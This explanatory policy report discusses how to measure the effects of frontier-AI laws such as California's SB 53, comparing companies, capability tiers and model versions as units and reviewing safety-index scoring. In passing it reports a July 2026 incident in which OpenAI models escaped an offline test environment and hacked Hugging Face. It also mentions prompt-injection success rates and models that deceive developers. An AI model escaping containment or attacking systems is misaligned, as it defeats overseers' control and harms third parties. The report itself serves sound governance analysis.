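# Measuring the effects of AI regulation: developer practices, capability tiers or model versions

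## What an evaluation of AI regulation measures, and on what

An evaluation of a regulation measures what the regulation changed. Several governments have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Evaluating these laws is like evaluating rules for cars or medicines, except that the products change faster. A car stays on the road for years and a medicine keeps its formula, but an AI company may replace its leading model within months. Judging a law fairly takes years, and by then most of the models on the market when the law began will be out of date, so the evaluator has to track something that lasts longer than a model.

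One example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The developers it covers must, among other things, publish information about their most advanced models and report serious safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts roughly five to eight covered companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

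Suppose the California legislature asks an evaluator to report at the end of 2028, three years after SB 53 took effect, on what the law has done. The evaluator will already have some data, because the statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires state offices to publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and of whistleblower reports from January 2027. But the legislature wants to know how many incidents there would have been without the law, which a count of incidents in 2027 does not show.

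Other governments have a stake in the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report also describes the dilemma behind the law, which is that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early on a fast-moving technology, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, but an important part of that evidence will be missing if nobody can tell what the law itself changed.

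### The regime effect and the before-and-after comparison

The regime effect is the difference between what happened under a law and what would have happened without it. An evaluator can observe California's AI companies in 2028 with SB 53 in force, but has to estimate what those companies would have done that year without it.

An evaluation of AI regulation needs an outcome and a unit of evaluation. The outcome is what the evaluator records to detect a difference, such as whether outside testers saw a model before its release, or how often attackers got past its safeguards. The unit of evaluation is the thing the evaluator measures and compares, such as a company, a group of similar models, or one model version. The two are easy to confuse because an evaluator may collect an outcome at one level and compare it at another. For example, an evaluator may record whether outside testers got early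 access to each release, then compare companies by the share of their releases that got such access.

The most obvious method is a before-and-after comparison. The evaluator records the outcome before the law takes effect, records it again some time afterwards, and subtracts. The trouble is that the result adds together two things:

before-and-after difference = regime effect + drift

Drift is the change that would have happened without the law. In an invented example, a company gives outside testers early access to 3 of its 10 releases in 2025 and to 8 of its 10 releases in 2028, a before-and-after difference of 50 percentage points. If the company would have reached 6 out of 10 without any law, because its customers had begun to ask for outside testing, then 30 of those points are drift and the regime effect is 20. An evaluator who reports 50 has overstated the law's effect by a factor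 of two and a half. The 3 and the 8 come from records, but the 6 has to be estimated, and most of the difficulty in evaluating a law lies in defending that kind of estimate.

There is good reason to expect a lot of drift in the practices SB 53 covers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework (a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models) more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, but the increase came before the law took effect. The law may still have contributed, since the bill had been public since January 2025 and some companies may have been preparing for it. Because the number was already growing, the legislature would learn very little about the law's effect by comparing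 a count from before 2026 with one from 2028.

Technical outcomes were also changing before SB 53. Bengio and colleagues also looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. According to the developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate of these attacks fell slightly over time, though attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the rate keeps falling after January 2026, a before-and-after comparison will make SB 53 appear responsible for a decline that began well before it.

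Events after the law took effect make its effects even harder to isolate. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was responding by strengthening its controls on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and testing them in more isolated environments. In November California's attorney general sued the company under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. An evaluator who finds much tighter testing at OpenAI in 2028 will have at least three possible explanations: SB 53, the attack and the lawsuit.

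Drift can also make a useful law look harmful in a before-and-after comparison. *Trust but Verify* predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models grow more capable. Reported incidents could therefore rise from 2026 to 2028 even if SB 53 prevented many others.

The rules are also changing. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 and nine days later issued an executive order that brings some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November an expert panel he had convened recommended widening the reporting of AI incidents and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature adopts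 those proposals, the number of reports may rise simply because more events qualify. The evaluator would also have to decide whether "the law" means SB 53 as it stood in January 2026 or includes everything California has since added to it.

### Versions, families, practices and tiers

In ordinary use the word "model" covers several things, and an evaluator who mixes them up will compare the wrong objects.

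A model version is one released or internally used state of a model, with its own safeguards and weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the abilities of AI models, lists versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash from April, June and September 2025, with somewhat different scores. A result reported for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" without a date could therefore refer to any of them. A study can also mistake two settings of one version for two versions. For example, Epoch has separate rows for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at two levels of reasoning effort, but the version is the same.

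A model family is a line of versions that a developer sells under one name and periodically updates. In Anthropic's Claude Opus family, Opus 4 appeared in May 2025, 4.1 in August and 4.5 in November, followed by 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between February and May 2026. A family has some appeal as a unit of analysis, since this one existed both before and after SB 53 took effect. But little except the name stays constant. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.8, the family's score on Epoch's capability index rose from about 143 to 158. A company can also rename, split or drop a family for marketing reasons.

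A developer practice is an activity a company repeats or an arrangement it maintains, such as testing before release, a safety team's reporting line or regular updates to a safety framework. OpenAI's testing of agents in isolated environments is one example. A company can continue a practice through any number of releases, so an evaluator can look for it in 2025 and again in 2028.

A capability tier groups models of similar ability, whoever made them. Its limits come either from a developer's own threshold or from an outside scale. As an example of developers' thresholds, Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models after internal tests could not rule out that the models might help somebody create a biological weapon. One outside scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks,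 or standard tests, into one number. The tier from 150 to 155 points includes Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 with a score of 153.43, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026 with a score of 153.41. SB 53 took effect between the two releases, so this tier contains models from before and after the law.

### How fast versions succeed one another

Anthropic released four models in fifteen weeks during the summer of 2026. Epoch AI dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, the day the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published scores for it. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Reuters reported that of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

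The leading model has also changed often across the industry. Epoch looked at which model had the highest score on its index over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. At that pace, the lead would change about 22 times in the three years from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

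Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and it says that several of the leads would lengthen moderately if only statistically significant changes counted. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, each with an uncertainty range of more than ten points, so the two are almost equally likely to be in the lead. Seven weeks is the median time a model stays the best available, which is shorter than its working life, since customers may go on using it long after it loses the lead. If the median were doubled to allow for all the doubtful changes, there would still be about eleven changes of leader in three years.

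To measure a change, an evaluator has to measure the same thing twice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, about five weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, five weeks after. If testers find that Opus 4.6 is more likely to refuse dangerous requests, they have found a difference between two models. Opus 4.6 has different weights and scores about six points higher on Epoch's index, and either could explain the result even if the law had no effect. There is no measurement of Opus 4.6 from 2025 because it was not yet on the market, and a measurement of Opus 4.5 from November 2025 cannot show what Anthropic did once the law applied.

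Testing a version both before and after a law takes effect is of limited help in measuring the law's effect, even if the version stays on sale throughout. Its weights are fixed, so the second test should give much the same result as the first. If the developer has meanwhile added a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the safeguards have changed, and by the definition above the second test is of a new version. The law can alter the company's conduct around the version, such as who gets access to it or how closely staff monitor its use, but an evaluator who measures those changes is measuring the company rather than the version.

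Results from single versions are still useful because nearly all other results are built from them. In the invented example, each release supplied one observation, and the company's record in 2025 was compared with its record in 2028. That comparison would still be valid even if all ten releases from 2025 were obsolete by 2028.

### The two questions

An evaluator needs a unit that exists both before and after 1 January 2026 and that SB 53 could plausibly affect. Companies and their practices meet both conditions, but there are few companies, and a better procedure on paper may not produce a safer model. Grouping models into capability tiers lets the evaluator measure the models themselves, but the tiers shift as models improve. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Three more years at that rate would add 42 points, more than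 the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129 points) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161). The most capable tier of 2028 would then contain no models from before the law.

The other question is when old results still apply. A report at the end of 2028 will rest largely on models that developers have already replaced, while the legislature will be deciding about models from 2029 and later. Using an effect measured in one group to estimate the effect in another is called transport, and it is sound only if the differences between the groups meet certain conditions. Suppose an evaluator shows that SB 53 led companies to catch more dangerous flaws in 2026 models before release. Whether the same duties would lead them to catch as many in a far more capable successor depends on what kinds of flaws it has and whether the old tests can still find them.

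## Choosing the unit from what the law requires

An evaluator can start choosing a unit of evaluation by reading the law. Every duty in SB 53 binds a company, because the attorney general can only sue a company, but the duties have different triggers. A large developer must review its safety framework every year, even if it releases nothing that year. It must publish a transparency report on a model's uses, limits and risks whenever it deploys a new model. It must also send the state an incident report when something goes badly wrong. The evaluator can classify each duty by whether another year, another model or another incident would require the company to perform it again.

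### The duties in four sets of rules

The table below sorts the main duties in this way. The California entries follow the text in AGORA. The New York entries follow New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries follow Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The last row covers the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that developers can sign to show how they meet the Act's duties on the most capable models.

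| Law and status in late 2026 | Duties that act on the company | Duties that act on a model | Duties that act on an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; protect whistleblowers | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
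| New York, RAISE Act: in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send summaries of risks from internal use; file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years | Publish a transparency report, as in California | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315: in force from 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; send summaries of risks from internal use; file a yearly disclosure statement; protect whistleblowers | Publish a transparency report, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form | Report within 72 hours |
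| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: duties on general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Under the Code, keep a safety framework and assign responsibility for severe risks within the company | Notify the Commission of each model above a computing threshold; evaluate the model and reduce its risks; under the Code, submit a report on it | Report serious incidents; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

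The California, New York and Illinois laws resemble one another by design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the third such state law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*).

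The dates matter for evaluating SB 53 because it is the only one of these state laws in force in 2026. From 2027, the same companies will owe very similar duties in New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. If a company reports an incident to California within three days in 2028, New York's shorter deadline is a likelier reason for the speed than California's 15-day limit.

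The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions an Illinois law that starts in 2027 and includes independent audits, but the statute delays the audits until 2028. A report due at the end of 2028 can therefore draw on at most one round of audits, with no earlier round for comparison.

Incidents, which have a column in the table, make a poor unit of evaluation because an incident exists only if something went wrong, so an evaluator cannot observe the same one before and after a law. They are outcomes to count per company or per tier. There may also be few to count. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 sets a high threshold, requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's yearly summaries will also be anonymous and aggregated,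 so an evaluator will need the underlying reports to count incidents per company. The statute allows state officials to pass those reports to the legislature, so an evaluator working for the legislature should ask for them early.

### What counts as one model

When a legal duty applies to a model, the evaluator has to know when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, as the starting point. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, even after release, counts as further development of that model.

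Suppose a developer completes one large pre-training run and releases five versions over the next year as it continues to train the model. These are five model versions, since each has its own weights, but they count as one model under the Commission's guidelines. Under SB 53, the developer might have to publish between one and five transparency reports, depending on how many of the four updates modified the model "substantially".

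The Code of Practice uses a wider or narrower meaning of "model" depending on the task. When a developer assesses risk, it has to consider all the relevant versions. This makes sense because a version without safeguards that only staff use could be dangerous even if the public version is not. When a developer compares two models, for instance to show that a new one is "similarly safe or safer", it uses a single version of each. A comparison needs two specific versions to test, and a result for a set of versions could hide a large difference within the set.

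California's SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. It largely leaves the matter to large developers, each of which must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York and Illinois use almost the same words. This spares developers a report for every small adjustment, but it also lets a company change the number of its reports by changing its own rule. Suppose a company treats 8 of its 10 updates as substantial in 2026 and only 4 of 10 similar updates in 2028. Its reports will halve although its models are changing just as much as before. An evaluator should therefore write down a definition of a version at the start and apply it to every year and every company, whatever the companies call their releases.

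SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through updates. Two versions in the same family may look alike to customers even though only the later one requires a transparency report.

### The argument for regulating companies

One response to these difficulties is to apply laws on the most advanced AI to large developers as organisations instead of to individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that companies at the frontier change far more slowly than the models they build.

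Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their argument with the weakness of computing thresholds. A threshold on the computing power used in training is useful only if training largely determines what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, also improved when they had more time to work on an answer, which uses computing power after training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed. The total is also hard to define. A developer may spend computing power on generating artificial training data or on a training run that fails, and states could reasonably differ on how to count these.

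A law could name dangerous abilities directly instead of using computing power as a proxy. But if finding such an ability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Rules about the properties of individual models would miss these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a lapse in procedure can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer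 does next, which is one reason drug regulation can focus on the product.

They consider two objections. One is that a company might split its research spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches the threshold. They answer that courts and regulators have long experience with such manoeuvres, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. This seems right, and SB 53 already adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to its own.

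The objection that company thresholds cover too little is harder to answer. Dangerous abilities may spread until even a small developer's model, well behind the frontier, can help somebody build a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for the largest developers. They say they have no very good answer for other developers. California's legislature also wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

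Computing thresholds also leave gaps. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that SB 53's threshold would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although these had been far easier to hijack in US government tests than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whichever kind of threshold the law uses, evaluating only covered developers will not show the legislature how much risk lies outside the law.

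SB 53 combines the two approaches. Most of its duties apply only to companies that have both more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above the computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a mixture as a possible intermediate step. The group of covered developers can change, either because a company crosses a threshold or because the legislature moves one. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions need updating. The evaluator should record when each company came under the law, so that the arrival of a new company is not mistaken for a change in behaviour among those already covered.

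### Regulating a company and measuring it

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whom a law should bind, which is a different question from what an evaluator should measure once the law exists. A rule requiring banks to hold more capital binds banks, but someone judging the rule may care most about how many depositors lose money. Similarly, SB 53 could bind companies and still be judged partly by how their models behave.

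Some of the argument for regulating companies also applies to evaluation. An evaluator who tests only models will learn nothing about stolen algorithms or sabotage by staff. But the difficulty of writing a good threshold matters much less. A legislature has to decide in advance which models a law will cover, and a developer needs to know before training whether the law will apply. An evaluator looking back from 2028 can wait for test results and then sort the models by their measured capabilities. A capability tier can therefore be a poor trigger for a law and still be a good unit for evaluating one. But the evaluator should prefer an outside scale where possible, because a tier based on developers' own thresholds brings back their incentive not to look for dangerous abilities.

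*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, 2023) makes a similar distinction between governance audits and model audits. A governance audit examines how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model, including its abilities and weaknesses. A company can do well in one and badly in the other, so an evaluator has to know which kind of audit produced a finding.

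The yearly audit in Illinois is mainly a governance audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, may not make payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. None of this requires the auditor to test a model. Because the law lets each company write its own framework, an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak one.

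California has no such audit because the legislature removed the requirement from SB 53 before passing it, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note. But SB 53 and the Illinois law require frameworks on the same ten subjects in almost identical language, so an Illinois audit of OpenAI or Anthropic will also provide evidence about practices that California regulates. New York may supply more evidence about models. Infobae reports that a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review companies' frameworks, which would combine the two kinds of audit.

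### Four criteria for choosing a unit

An evaluator can compare possible units on four criteria: whether the law's duties apply to the unit (as recorded in the table of laws), how long the unit lasts, how close it is to the harm the law is meant to prevent, and whether there are enough units to compare. The scores below are judgments for an evaluation of SB 53 that covers 2025 to 2028.

| Criterion | Companies | Capability tiers | Model versions |
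|---|---|---|---|
| Where the duty lands | Good for frameworks, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protection | Fair: the law reaches tiers through thresholds in each company's framework | Good for transparency reports |
| How long the unit lasts | Good: most will exist throughout | Fair: the band stays, but the models in it change | Poor: weights are fixed and successors arrive within months |
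| How close it is to harm | Poor: a practice prevents harm only if it changes how staff build, guard or use models | Good: testers can measure dangerous abilities and safeguards | Good: testers can measure the exact system that people use |
| How many units exist | Poor: roughly five to eight | Fair: few bands, but several models in each | Good: dozens over the period |

Tiers score only fair on the first criterion because SB 53 requires each company to define its own thresholds for dangerous abilities instead of sorting models into official bands. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so one company may have three levels and another two. Companies must also explain which protections follow from the results of assessing models against their thresholds. An outside scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index makes companies comparable, but its bands will not match the points where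 each company's rules require stronger safeguards.

A capability tier defined as a five-point band on Epoch's index has no end date, since anyone can release a model in it in 2028. But at the index's recent rate of increase, the leading models cross the band in a little over four months. After that, new models in the band will mostly be cheaper ones or ones from slower developers, and they may differ from the earlier models in much more than their release date.

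The evaluator should first rule out units that the duty does not cover or that do not last long enough, and then use closeness to harm and number to help choose among the rest. Adding up the scores instead would be a mistake. Versions would easily rank first, with three "good" scores, but a unit that does not exist both before and after the law cannot show a change, however many there are. Having few companies makes an estimate less certain but not meaningless. Versions ruled out as the unit still supply observations for the unit that replaces them.

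### Two duties in SB 53 that need different units

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The duty applies to the company and recurs whether or not it releases anything, which matters because a model used internally may never be released. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the models escaped from a test environment, so a study limited to public releases could have overlooked the practice that failed.

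The company is the right unit here, even though it scores poorly on number and closeness to harm. It lasts, the legal duty applies to it directly, and it is the only one of the three units that covers models outsiders cannot see.

However, the number of summaries would be a bad outcome to record. Companies had no duty to send them to California before 2026, so a company that follows the standard schedule will go from none to four a year just by complying. The evaluator should instead record the practice that the summaries cover, such as whether the company assessed a new model's risks before its staff began to use it extensively. Dated internal records could show whether it already did so in 2025.

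For the transparency report, the evaluator needs to use the model version as the unit instead, because the requirements apply to each new or substantially modified model. With each one, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The evaluator also has a usable baseline, because developers were already publishing system cards (documents on a model's tests, abilities and risks) before the law, and SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

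Model versions do not last, so the evaluator has to group them, and grouping them by capability tier works better than pooling them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers publish full risk results for 9 in 10 models in a high tier and 3 in 10 in a lower one, both in 2025 and in 2028. If they release 10 high-tier and 30 lower-tier models in 2025, they publish full results for 18 of the 40, or 45%. If they release 30 high-tier and 10 lower-tier models in 2028, they publish full results for 30 of the 40, or 75%. The pooled rate rises by 30 percentage points even though neither tier's rate has changed, and comparing within tiers avoids this error.

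The evaluator should still record which company released each version. A developer usually prepares its system cards similarly for each release, so ten cards from one company provide less independent evidence than ten cards from ten companies. If most of the high-tier models in 2025 came from one developer and most in 2028 came from another, a difference between the years might reflect the two companies' habits rather than the effect of SB 53.

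## Measuring developers' commitments and conduct

An evaluator who studies companies needs to record what each one has publicly promised (its commitments) and what it has done (its conduct). Commitments are easier to collect because companies publish them, mostly in their safety frameworks, but a company can break them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

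To measure both commitments and conduct, the evaluator needs indicators, which are practices or outcomes defined precisely enough that two people would record the same value. "Business days between an outside tester's first access and the model's release" is an indicator, but "takes outside testing seriously" is not, because two people could read the same file and disagree.

### Scoring published commitments

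To score a framework, an evaluator lists criteria, decides what wording would satisfy each one, scores the document on each and takes a weighted average. In a study by SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, Stelling and colleagues did this for the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

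Each criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. On the criterion for outside audits, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but scored 75%, because the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its own procedures. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not an audit of the whole framework. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned outside expertise but promised no audit. Throughout, a company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

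Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Microsoft 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting provisions that others have already written. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%.

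These scores show whether a company has made a promise, not how good the promise is. A company could set its danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them before release and still score well for having thresholds. The ranking also depends on the criteria. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, which also counts factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

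For an evaluation of SB 53, the study is mainly useful as a baseline, because it scored policies from before the law took effect: Anthropic's from May 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. Scoring the 2028 frameworks on the same 65 criteria would show how commitments changed.

An evaluator who tracks commitments over time needs to compare the same kind of document each time. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and SaferAI scored only the policy because it was more comprehensive. Comparing the 2025 policy with a 2028 version of the compliance framework could show a fall in commitments even if Anthropic had withdrawn none. It would be safer to score both documents and note which one contains each commitment.

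SB 53 might also lower the scores by itself. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". The resulting drop in score would be an effect of the law on commitments, but staff may still be testing models exactly as they did before.

### Two broader indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as commitments. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, began the series in November 2024 with six companies. The Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside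 experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had dropped from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. The evaluator should use the numbers to track a company over time, because the letters are too crude. The institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its scorecard but as a C+ in its commentary.

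SB 53 took effect between these two editions, but the changes may not be due to the law, because the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert. The experts can weigh the indicators in an area as they like, so an evaluator can't subtract the effect of the new indicators afterwards. But both belong to the area of current harms, so they could leave that area out and compare the average of the other five.

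Some critics doubt the graders' neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that publish their models' weights, which lets customers add their own safety controls. These are reasons for caution when comparing companies with each other, but they matter less when comparing a company with its own past, because the grader's errors cancel out if it is equally strict every year.

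Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

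| Project | What it scores | Size | Who scores | Can an evaluator compare years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Promises in safety frameworks | 12 companies, 65 criteria | One researcher per area, then two reviewers | Yes, by applying the same criteria to later frameworks |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Policies, practices and test results | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | Partly: 35 indicators carried over, but with no fixed weights |
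| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | Public disclosure | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Two team members, independently | Not directly: only 9 indicators stayed the same in 2025 |

### Separating a new rubric from a real decline

The fall from 58 to about 41 points may be partly due to a change in how transparency was measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed its indicators for the first time in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. Previously a company could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same words in both years could therefore lose the point.

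The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the team compiled their reports from public sources.

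Still, part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

An evaluator could measure that part by having the same people score both years' documents with both rubrics, using only companies that appear in both years. The average scores in this table are invented.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
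| 2024 documents | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 documents | 52 | 45 |

A comparison of the published results would set the top-left cell against the bottom-right cell, which shows a fall of 15 points. Comparing cells within a column keeps the rubric fixed. Disclosure fell by 8 points under the old rubric and by 5 under the new one, so changes in the companies' disclosure account for between 5 and 8 of the 15 points, and the change of rubric accounts for the other 7 to 10. The two estimates differ because the rubrics cover different things, and the evaluator should report both.

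When an evaluator scores old documents with new questions, a company's silence may only mean that nobody asked, because the Stanford team did not ask companies in 2024 about some of the topics it added in 2025. If so, the 50 in the top right is too low, and the real fall under the new rubric is larger than 5. The evaluator can reduce this problem by leaving out the indicators on which companies had no earlier reason to comment. Removing dates and model names from the documents would also help, so that the scorers' expectations about each year do not affect their marks.

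SaferAI has already made a small comparison of this kind. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during its study, and Stelling and colleagues scored the old and new versions on the same criteria. Several scores fell, and the drops cannot be due to a change in criteria.

### Testing windows

Evaluators can compare conduct over time more easily if they record it as dated events, noting for each the company, the model version, what happened and the evidence for the date. Contracts, emails and access logs from 2025 may still exist in 2028, so evaluators can often reconstruct a baseline after a law has taken effect.

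A testing window is the time outside evaluators have with a model before its release. The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for evaluations. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the Code must normally have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, and must give those evaluators enough access, information, time and other resources.

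The institute's 2025 data on these windows are too coarse to compare properly with the Code's example of 20 business days. The institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI answered more than two weeks and up to three for GPT-5, which is at most 15 business days. Google DeepMind answered more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could be above or below 20 business days. xAI answered more than five weeks for Grok 4. The longest window may also not be typical, since a company could give one evaluator five weeks and the others three days.

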